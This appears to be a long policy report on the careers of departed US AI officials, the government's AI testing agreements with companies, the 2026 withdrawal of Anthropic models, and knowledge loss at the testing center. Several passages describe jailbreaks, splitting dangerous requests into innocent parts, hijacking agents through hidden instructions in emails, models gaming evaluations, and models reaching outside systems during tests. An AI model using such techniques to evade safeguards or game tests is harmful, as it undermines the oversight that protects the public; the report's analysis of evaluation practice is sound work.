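- Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, also went to OpenAI.
- Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, left to run the American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit. The institute announced her appointment in October 2024, before the presidential election, according to Nextgov's *NIST director to exit in January* (2024).

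| Destination | Six confirmed moves | With the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 3 | 9 |
| Independent evaluators, think tanks and other nonprofits | 2 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 1 |
| State governments | 0 | 0 |
| Other federal bodies | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 13 |

The companies' share rises from half to more than two-thirds, but mainly because of who collects this information. Watchdogs look for officials who join the industry, and companies announce hires who will impress customers and investors. For example, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) covers only officials with ties to the industry. Such a tracker can show that many officials went to AI companies, but not what share did, because it leaves out everyone who went elsewhere.

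Senior people are also much easier to trace. When a former White House adviser speaks at a conference, the organizers publish a biography, but there is no press release when an engineer who spent 2024 repairing a benefits system takes a job with a state health department. The zeros for state governments and other federal bodies are therefore poor evidence of how many people moved there.

The count will probably shift further toward companies. Ball spent most of a year at think tanks before joining OpenAI, and others may make the same move.

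A fairer method is to start with a staff list compiled before anyone left and trace everyone on it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, is one such list. Its new appointees included Christiano, Adam Russell and Rob Reich, who joined Kelly and Tabassi. In this small sample of five, at least two did not leave for an AI company. Tabassi went to a think tank, and Christiano still worked at the center in September 2026. Kelly went to an AI company. Russell and Reich came from universities and may have returned to them, but their later posts are unconfirmed.

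Sacks was right about several senior Biden officials but wrong if he meant most of the people who worked on AI. Five Biden officials in the wider count went to Anthropic. Even if the AI talent surge had hired all five, they would be only 2% of its roughly 250 hires.

The companies hired former Trump officials as well as Democrats. By October 2026, Anthropic had appointed at least two that year, one of them to its board, and OpenAI had hired at least three, according to 东方财富网's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Some of them may already be counted above. AI companies seem to want people who know the current government, whichever party runs it.

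Of the people in the table, Tabassi and Schwartz had done the most work on measuring AI systems, the expertise the testing center most needs, and neither joined an AI company. Two people are too few to establish a trend, but there is also no confirmed case so far of a government evaluator leaving to test models for a company, though it would be surprising if nobody had done so.

Frazier suggested in February 2025 that experts displaced from NIST might cluster at particular companies or start new ones. He compared the 497 people NIST was reportedly about to dismiss with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. The comparison overstates the number of displaced experts, because many of the 497 worked on semiconductor subsidies and NIST never dismissed most of the 497. The roughly 89 people who left NIST's Information Technology Laboratory would be a better group to trace, but there is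 no public list of where they went.

### Engineers and other less visible staff

There seems to be no published survey of what the almost 20,000 technology workers who left the federal government did next. The closest evidence is about a very different group, former staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid.

USAID lost 97% of its staff within weeks in 2025. Most were still out of work a year later, according to a New York Times article cited in Nextgov's *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*. Some former managers were applying for part-time jobs in shops.

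Technologists probably did better than aid workers. Many aid workers lost their jobs just as other aid organizations lost the federal money that might have paid to hire them, whereas banks, hospitals and software companies all employ data engineers. But the federal cuts put thousands of technologists on the job market at once, many of them around Washington.

The Nextgov commentary also argues that many former officials had useful skills but had lost the setting that made those skills valuable. This applies to some technologists. An engineer can program anywhere, but detailed knowledge of how one agency stores disability claims is worth much less elsewhere, except to the agency's contractors.

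Kristen Cordell, one of the commentary's two authors, helped set up a free coaching network for former colleagues and drew on thousands of hours of conversations. People who ask for coaching are more likely to be struggling, so her impressions are biased in the opposite direction from lists of officials hired by AI companies. Most federal technologists who left probably took ordinary technical jobs that neither a watchdog nor a coach would record.

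### What a former evaluator can take to a company

A company that hires a former evaluator gains someone who knows how the government tests models. Suppose a government team gives a model fifty attempts at each hacking problem, lets it use certain software, and alerts senior officials if it solves more than a third of them. A company that knew this could run the same kind of test early and fix what it found. It could also train the model to do well on such tests without making it safer. The government can replace the questions fairly easily, but replacing its method would take much longer.

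Former officials also bring contacts. The Revolving Door Project, which criticizes the industry's influence, points out that Anthropic hired former officials who know about national security and AI infrastructure while it was lobbying on those subjects. The company spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. OpenAI said Driscoll would help its teams understand what national security institutions need.

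Contacts among political appointees lose much of their value when the government changes. Kelly and Chhabra knew Biden's White House well, but nearly everyone they dealt with there left when they did. By June 2025 Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican as its head of government relations, according to Varnham O'Regan. Contacts among career staff last longer, and a former evaluator probably has more of them than a former White House adviser.

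An evaluator's most valuable skill may be judgment, such as knowing whether a model scored low because it is incapable or because the testers prompted it poorly. Evaluators often had much of this judgment before they joined the government. Christiano, for example, had already worked on AI safety at OpenAI and at his own nonprofit. A company that hires such a person from the government may be getting back skills that came from the industry.

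Former officials must protect classified information for life, so a former evaluator can't tell a new employer what intelligence agencies know about a foreign weapons program. Former evaluators also can't share the trade secrets of companies whose models they tested.

Separate ethics rules restrict whom former officials can lobby. Federal law permanently bars them from representing a new employer to the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter in which they took a substantial part. The testing agreement that US AISI signed with Anthropic under Kelly would probably count as such a matter. But the ban mainly covers contact with the government, so former officials can generally still advise their new colleagues in private.

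The rules work much better for documents and facts than for experience. An evaluator might find, for example, that one company's safeguards fail whenever a user splits a dangerous request into small, innocent-looking parts. An evaluator who then joins a rival company must not reveal this finding, but will almost certainly check the new employer's safeguards for the same weakness. It is hard to call this wrong, and it even makes the rival's model safer.

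### What the public can still gain

A former evaluator can do useful safety work inside a company. Company staff can test a model months before the government sees it and can fix a fault themselves, while government testers can only report it. But the company decides whether to act on the results and how much to publish, and it can move the evaluator to other work.

The public benefit therefore depends on the job. Kelly works on beneficial uses of AI, Chhabra and Ball work on policy, and Meyer handles business with federal agencies. These jobs may well be worthwhile, but none replaces an independent check on dangerous capabilities.

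Independent organizations can do more of their work in public. *Reality Check*, by Schwartz and co-authors including two from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, argues that conventional tests reveal little about AI's effects in the real world. ARIA was set up to study a similar problem. In a 2026 interview, *Beyond the Benchmark*, Schwartz describes much of risk management as "old school" work, such as talking to people across an organization and mapping how they do their jobs. Anyone can read and use this research. The testing center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems by August 2026, ABC News reported, so the public may see more of Schwartz's work than that of the officials who stayed.

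An outside organization still can't see classified information about threats, and a company has less reason to let it test an unreleased model than to let the government do so. These limits matter less in Schwartz's field, because researchers can study the effects of AI on schools or workplaces after a model is released.

Christiano's appointment involves a different tradeoff, because he took on work for OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, without leaving the government. He sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and attends meetings of OpenAI's board without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was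 on track to make this risk acceptable, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it acted well.

The appointment gives OpenAI's overseers someone who understands both the technology and how the government tests it. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the government's testing center, but he takes no part in anything related to OpenAI or in any evaluation of a model, according to OpenAI Foundation. Keeping him out of all evaluations makes sense, since a harsh finding about Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. But the center's former head of AI safety can no longer help with its central task, and a count of departures would not include him.

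Christiano can still advise the center on general methods and standards, and he may prevent more harm at OpenAI than he could have as one adviser in a small office. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he does, because much of a board committee's work is private. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and its competitors by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the same standard applies to the former officials who work for them.

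## What happened to testing agreements with AI companies

AI companies kept giving the US testing center access to their models after the officials who arranged that access had left. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements under Biden, and by May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed too. But the testing became more secret and more focused on national security. In June 2026 the government showed it could force a company to withdraw a model whether or not the company had an agreement.

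### What the 2024 agreements provided

US AISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

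Neither memorandum appears to be public, so outsiders don't know how much notice the companies had to give, how long testers could use a model, or which other officials could see the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every leading developer.

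A memorandum of understanding normally records what two organizations intend to do, and neither can usually sue the other for failing to do it. If Anthropic had released a model without showing it to US AISI first, the institute could have complained but probably could not have stopped the release.

This informality helped the agreements survive the change of president. NIST presented them as building on Executive Order 14110 and on companies' promises to the Biden administration, but they did not legally depend on the order. Congress had given NIST general powers to do research with industry, and Trump's revocation of the order did not affect those powers. The agreements were between a government body and two companies, so nobody had to sign them again when Elizabeth Kelly resigned as director. They would have ended if either side had stopped cooperating, but neither did.

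### How the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI first published test results together in November 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Before the release of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, Anthropic gave both institutes temporary access to the model, and each ran its own tests of the model's skill in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards against misuse.

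Much of the work was elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran draft tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that held the model back. A model might fail a hacking task, for example, only because the instructions are confusing. Staff then corrected the prompts and the test environment, ran the full tests and reviewed the results, finding and fixing a few remaining bugs in the tasks.

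For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent, meaning it could act through software instead of only answering questions. Their program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command, such as running a script. The program ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model finished or reached its limit.

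The institutes compared Sonnet with its previous version and two OpenAI models. The table shows the main results, with the best score by a comparison model in brackets.

| Area | US AISI's results | UK AISI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly well below human experts, but sometimes above them with specialist software | Not published |
| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of tasks at "apprentice" level (29%) |
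| Software and AI development | Improved other AI models by 57% of the best human improvement, on average (48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Safeguards | Publicly known attacks usually worked | Public and private attacks routinely worked |

Small differences in these scores mean little. In the American hacking test of 40 challenges, Sonnet's 32.5% equals 13 challenges and the other model's 35% equals 14. The institutes calculated a standard error, which indicates how much a score might have varied with a different choice of tasks, by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, Sonnet's standard error is about 7 percentage points (√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074), nearly three times the gap between the models.

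The biology results show that testers can underestimate a model if they skip elicitation steps such as giving it tools. US AISI used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public question set about practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. When the testers gave it tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

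The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, including that jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, regularly worked. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records no change that Anthropic made in response. The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release, and the decision to release it remained with Anthropic.

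After the test, no single organization held everything needed to repeat it. Anthropic had the model, including the pre-release version. US AISI had its own prompts and agent software, but it took its main questions from public collections and printed the instructions for one of its automated graders in an appendix. UK AISI had 32 unpublished hacking challenges, private software tests and jailbreaks, and its biology findings. A later American team could therefore rebuild much of the US work but would need British help to repeat the rest. Private tests are especially valuable because a company is unlikely to have trained its model on them.

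The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way and published the results on 18 December 2024. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. o1 then solved 18 of the 40 American hacking challenges, four more than the best comparison model, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. But it scored only 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks, where the best comparison model scored 46%. Either institute working alone could have drawn a misleading conclusion about how o1 compared with other models.

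Experts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, and three other federal bodies also helped US AISI test o1, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. So security agencies were already involved in testing before Trump returned to office.

### Renegotiation under Trump

The agreements mattered more after January 2025, because Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110 had ended developers' duty to report their own safety tests.

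Early in Trump's term, Axios reported that the center would probably turn from AI safety to speeding up AI. Instead, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the center kept testing models, published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. The June 2025 change of mission may have protected the agreements, because the new task list made voluntary agreements with developers one of the center's official duties.

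The center renegotiated its two original agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that the original two were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The changes follow Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so the center must have completed them after Trump announced the plan in July 2025.

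This table compares the terms that NIST and the spokesperson have described.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards or none |
| Purpose | To understand and reduce safety risks | To assess abilities and risks that affect national security, and to follow foreign competition |
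| Other participants | UK AISI, in giving feedback to the companies | Experts from across the US government, through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Use of results | Joint research and suggested improvements | Information for the government and voluntary product improvements |

The 2026 access is deeper in one respect, because testers can use versions of the models that don't refuse harmful requests. If a model with its safeguards on refuses to explain how to attack a power station, testers learn little about how much it could help someone who got around those safeguards. NIST did not mention this kind of access in 2024, though the institute may have had it.

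UK AISI is the clearest omission from the 2026 terms. Under the 2024 plan it was to help with feedback, but NIST did not mention it in May 2026. The stated purpose is also narrower. A study of whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice would have fitted the 2024 agreements' aim of understanding safety risks, but it has no obvious connection to national security. The change may be smaller in practice, because the 2024 tests already concentrated on hacking and biology. NIST's announcements are also only summaries, so the agreements themselves may cover subjects that NIST left out.

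### The June 2026 order and its voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created another way for the government to test AI models. The order doesn't mention the testing center or its agreements. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

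The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than that.

The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments are in charge, and NIST's director is only one of several officials they consult. The testing center had spent almost two years working with the leading developers, but the order put testing on hacking, the most urgent kind, under other agencies.

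Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days for the review, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post objects to the decision to classify the details of a supposedly voluntary system. Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so they can't find out how the government will judge their work.

The order rules out using the framework as a mandatory license. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that Trump could not have imposed licensing by executive order anyway, because that would have required a law authorizing it. The Congressional Research Service said that under a voluntary system, developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the dangers. It also noted that the order relied on existing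 funds and did not settle which organizations should do the technical work.

On 3 August a White House official said that the hacking tests were final, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework does stop them, Anthropic and OpenAI could struggle to join another joint test with UK AISI.

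The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). These include leading Chinese models, whose developers were unlikely to volunteer anyway. The testing center can examine open models without an agreement once they are public, as it did with DeepSeek's, but not before release, when a warning would be most useful.

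### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish its directive.

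The models were offline for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would start restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

The dispute began in earnest on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that people could jailbreak the models. An administration official claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the technology anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first refused to act on Amazon's warning, but a person close to the company denied this.

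They had already clashed a few weeks earlier, when the White House learned that an organization abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The person close to Anthropic described the organization as a global telecom company and said that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat.

The possibility of a jailbreak can't by itself explain such a severe response. In 2024 both institutes found they could routinely get around the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed on the market. By 2026, someone could do more harm after a jailbreak. Sonnet had solved about a third of a set of public hacking challenges, whereas the White House was worried enough about Mythos's hacking skills to write an executive order.

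Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed limit on how dangerous a model could be. This criticism is largely fair, since the Commerce Department already had a testing center with access to Anthropic's models and could have announced in advance which results would justify a withdrawal. A White House official defended the decision, telling Axios that "our hands were tied". If officials believed that foreign hackers could soon exploit the fault, they had a reason not to wait for a full evaluation.

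Cooperating with testers did not protect Anthropic from having to withdraw Fable. The company had shared its models with the center since 2024 and, by its own account, had government approval for Fable. A voluntary agreement covers what testers may see, but it doesn't limit what other officials may do under export control law.

On 26 June, OpenAI also restricted a release, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that the government had vetted, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE. OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In early July, the administration let OpenAI release the model widely.

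Critics on the left and the right concluded that the system was voluntary only in name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that the president can decide in secret which models companies may release, without rules that a court could enforce. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the program as involuntary preapproval.

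### The September 2026 company pact

On 29 September Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

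- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they don't hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks it as well;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers gives government testers a role. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, don't have to publish the findings, and face no penalty under the accord for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The text leaves open making the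 measures law later.

The accord doesn't replace the testing agreements, and the two lists of companies differ. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies whose agreements the center had announced by May.

Outside auditors could still usefully examine a company's internal controls throughout the year, which the center can't do. Its published tests took place in a limited period before a release. But auditors that a company chooses have a reason to keep it happy, and they probably can't see classified information. The accord would therefore be most useful if companies also kept giving the center access.

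### Whether the agreements proved durable

The agreements lasted partly because both sides benefited. Companies got free testing from specialists who could draw on the security agencies' knowledge, and the government saw models that no federal law required companies to show it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May 2026 that this record made new legislation unnecessary, since developers could agree to share models a few weeks before release.

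Anthropic kept its agreement with the testing center during its legal fight with the Defense Department, which supports this view. Both sides evidently found the arrangement worth keeping even though the company's relations with the rest of the government were very bad.

The three agreements of May 2026 are weaker evidence of the companies' goodwill. NIST announced them a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, so the companies may have signed partly to avoid stricter rules. Cooperation since June is even weaker evidence, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

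The center kept its access to the models, although it replaced the original memoranda with updated ones. A less favorable view is that the purpose, openness and staffing of the tests changed.

The most important change is the loss of openness. In late 2024, anyone could read how many hacking challenges Claude had solved and why the testers were unsure of their results. By autumn 2026, the center had stopped publishing its research and the White House was keeping its framework secret, so outsiders could not check either one.

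The decision not to publish was most likely a matter of policy rather than a result of staff departures. The center's first leaders had left by March 2025, but NIST spared the evaluators in that month's dismissals. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and a team that can do that much testing can also write reports.

No company with an agreement is publicly known to have refused to hand over a model. In 2024 a company that refused would have risked little more than criticism, but since June 2026 it would also have to consider whether the Commerce Department might respond with export controls.

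## What knowledge is lost when evaluators leave

An evaluator who leaves the US testing center takes skill and working relationships with them, but the center can keep their code, test questions and results. The center lost its first director and first chief technology officer in early 2025 and still produced detailed evaluations in mid-2026, so it must have kept a good deal of knowledge. Its condition since then is harder to judge, because in June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

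### The parts of technical memory

The center's technical memory has seven main parts, and a departure affects each one differently.

| Part | After a departure | How a team can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Written methods | Remain, but often omit steps the team found obvious | Have a newcomer follow them before the author leaves |
| Code | Remains, but stops working as models and software change | Give it a second maintainer; use widely shared tools |
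| Private test sets | Remain, until they leak or become too easy | Restrict access; keep writing new questions |
| Past results | Remain usable if the team recorded model versions and settings | Keep full logs; rerun old tests |
| Security clearances | Don't pass to a successor | Start clearing recruits early |
| Company contacts | The agreement remains, but personal trust doesn't | Have several people deal with each company |
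| Tacit skill | Mostly goes with the person | Have newcomers work beside experienced staff |

Tacit skill is know-how that people find hard to put into words. It matters more when a field has few written rules, and AI testing still has few. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in early 2026, described consistent practices for reproducible testing as "only beginning to emerge".

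Code is easier to hand over when outsiders use the same tools. For example, the center used Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, to rebuild ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. A recruit who has used Inspect elsewhere can understand much of that code on the first day.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates why private test sets are worth protecting. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 75% on a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, only 6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 42% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and was 36 points behind GPT-5.5. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so prior exposure to the public questions may not explain the whole difference. But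 CAISI needed its own questions to challenge Z.ai's claim that the model was roughly as good at coding as Anthropic's recent models.

Testers need past results to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than earlier ones. The center combines old and new results using item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the record of which models solved which tasks. In the method's simplest form, on the center's scale,

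odds of success = 10<sup>(ability − difficulty) / 400</sup>

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. If its ability is 400 points higher than the difficulty, its odds are ten times as high, which means it would solve the task about 91% of the time. Testers can therefore compare models that did not take all the same tests, as long as they still have the older results. The center's hacking scale still uses Cybench, the 40 public challenges that US AISI gave to Claude in 2024.

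Old scores are easy to misread without notes on how the team produced them. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI warned that its new censorship scores were not directly comparable with its earlier ones because it had added questions. A successor with only the two sets of scores might have reported a trend that did not exist. GLM-5.2 also has two published scores on ExploitBench, 21% from CAISI's own assessment and 24% from a joint assessment with UK AISI later the same month. The difference is small, but anyone comparing a future model with GLM-5.2 will need to know which setup produced which score.

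Security clearances and contacts are partly tied to individuals, so an agency can lose them when an evaluator leaves. The government has to investigate each new evaluator before granting access to classified information, which can take months. This delay became a bigger problem in June 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to measure models' hacking skills through a classified process.

The center's contacts seem to have held up better. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, the center compared Z.ai's model with versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that had their outer safety filters switched off. The companies must have arranged this for someone at the center, long after the officials who signed the first agreements had left.

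### Tacit skill in other fields

The sociologist Harry Collins showed how much technical work depends on unwritten knowledge. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he traced how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser that Canadian defense researchers had developed. No laboratory succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had dealt with people who had already built a working laser, though some laboratories failed even with such contact. One electrical lead had to be short, and some builders got this right without knowing that the length mattered, only because they had copied the layout of a working laser.

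Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar case about a much larger enterprise in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American bomb designers, who had detailed computer models but relied on judgment to decide when to trust them, particularly for a design unlike any they had tested. Newcomers learned this judgment over years of working with experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent part of the craft.

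They also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to build a first bomb than the United States had, although a spy had given Soviet scientists American design secrets and some British scientists had worked on the American project. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because both countries were also short of money and uranium after the war.

The best-known case of a government losing such knowledge involves Fogbank, a classified material in a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States stopped making it around 1989 and needed more when it began to refurbish the warheads about a decade later. GAO reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The resulting problems cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

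Better records would not have fully solved the problem. Engineers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory later explained that the material had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, and that a modern cleaning step removed this impurity. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance.

The most important tacit skill in AI testing is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. When the center gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower. An experienced evaluator who sees a low score suspects a cause like this and looks for it.

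AI testers are less likely than laser builders to notice that they lack a skill, because a badly run test still produces a score, while a badly built laser doesn't fire. A low score on a test of hacking or biology also looks reassuring. The center checked its setup for GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's own published results. It could not check its hacking tests this way because Z.ai had published no hacking results.

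AI testing also has advantages that these older fields lacked. Testers can copy software exactly, save every step of a test and rerun it years later. UK AISI and private groups can teach newcomers, and testers can turn some of their skill into code. For example, the center has built a program that automatically searches for ways to hijack an AI agent, usually by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. The program will still work if the people who wrote it leave, but someone has to notice when new models make its methods obsolete.

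Elicitation techniques also go out of date quickly. A prompt that helped a 2024 model may not help a 2026 one, so the center no longer needs some of what an evaluator who left two years ago knew. The habit of distrusting a low score remains useful, as does the experience of having been wrong.

### A staffing illustration

In a simple model of an evaluation team, each recruit needs six months of training, everyone is equally likely to leave at any time, and the team replaces leavers at once. After the first six months, the fully trained staff are those who were on the team six months earlier and have stayed. If a fraction *q* of the team leaves each year, the fully trained share is √(1 − *q*), which is 92% when 15% leave each year and 71% when half do.

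The table shows the position after two years. In the second row, the team takes six months to fill each vacancy, which is more realistic for a government agency.

| After two years | 15% leave each year | 50% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, if the team fills vacancies at once | 37 of 40 (92%) | 28 of 40 (71%) |
| Fully trained, if each vacancy lasts six months | 34 of 40 (85%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |
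| Members of the original team still there | 29 of 40 (72%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

If the team hires quickly, it can keep most of its posts filled with trained people even when half its staff leave every year. It could continue running tests and writing reports, and an outsider might not notice anything wrong. But only ten people would remember why the team had chosen a particular test two years earlier. If people needed two years to become fully competent, as they do with some tacit skills, those ten would also be the only fully competent staff.

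The totals greatly understate the risk to small specialist groups. Suppose three of the 40 know how to run the biology tests. The chance that all three leave within two years is about 2% at the lower exit rate and 42% at the higher one. If they did, the team could look well staffed but be unable to test for one of the most serious dangers.

These numbers are invented, and the center's own exit rate isn't public. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost nearly a quarter of its staff in 2025, which is between the two rates. The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave is probably too optimistic, because AI companies compete hardest for the most experienced people.

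### The center's output in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Fortune quoted a warning that the cuts expected at NIST would "severely impact the government's capacity." NIST kept the center's evaluators in the dismissals that followed, and their output since then does not suggest that the team collapsed.

By 5 May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models not yet released, according to NIST. NIST did not say when it began counting or how much work qualified as an evaluation, so a quick retest of an updated model may count the same as a month's study. The center had published only a few evaluations, so most of the 40 were probably private even before the June order.

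The published work allows a better check, because outsiders can examine how the center did it.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| 12 December 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Early 2026 | Draft guide to automated tests |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
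| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, with UK AISI |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guide to measuring uplift |

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the most informative of these because it describes the center's methods in some detail. Staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers instead of relying on Z.ai's. They tested its skill at hacking, programming, science and mathematics, how easily an attacker could hijack it, and whether it would help with dangerous requests. The model refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused when the center asked it to build working attacks step by step. A team that asked only the openly malicious questions would have thought the model much safer than it was.

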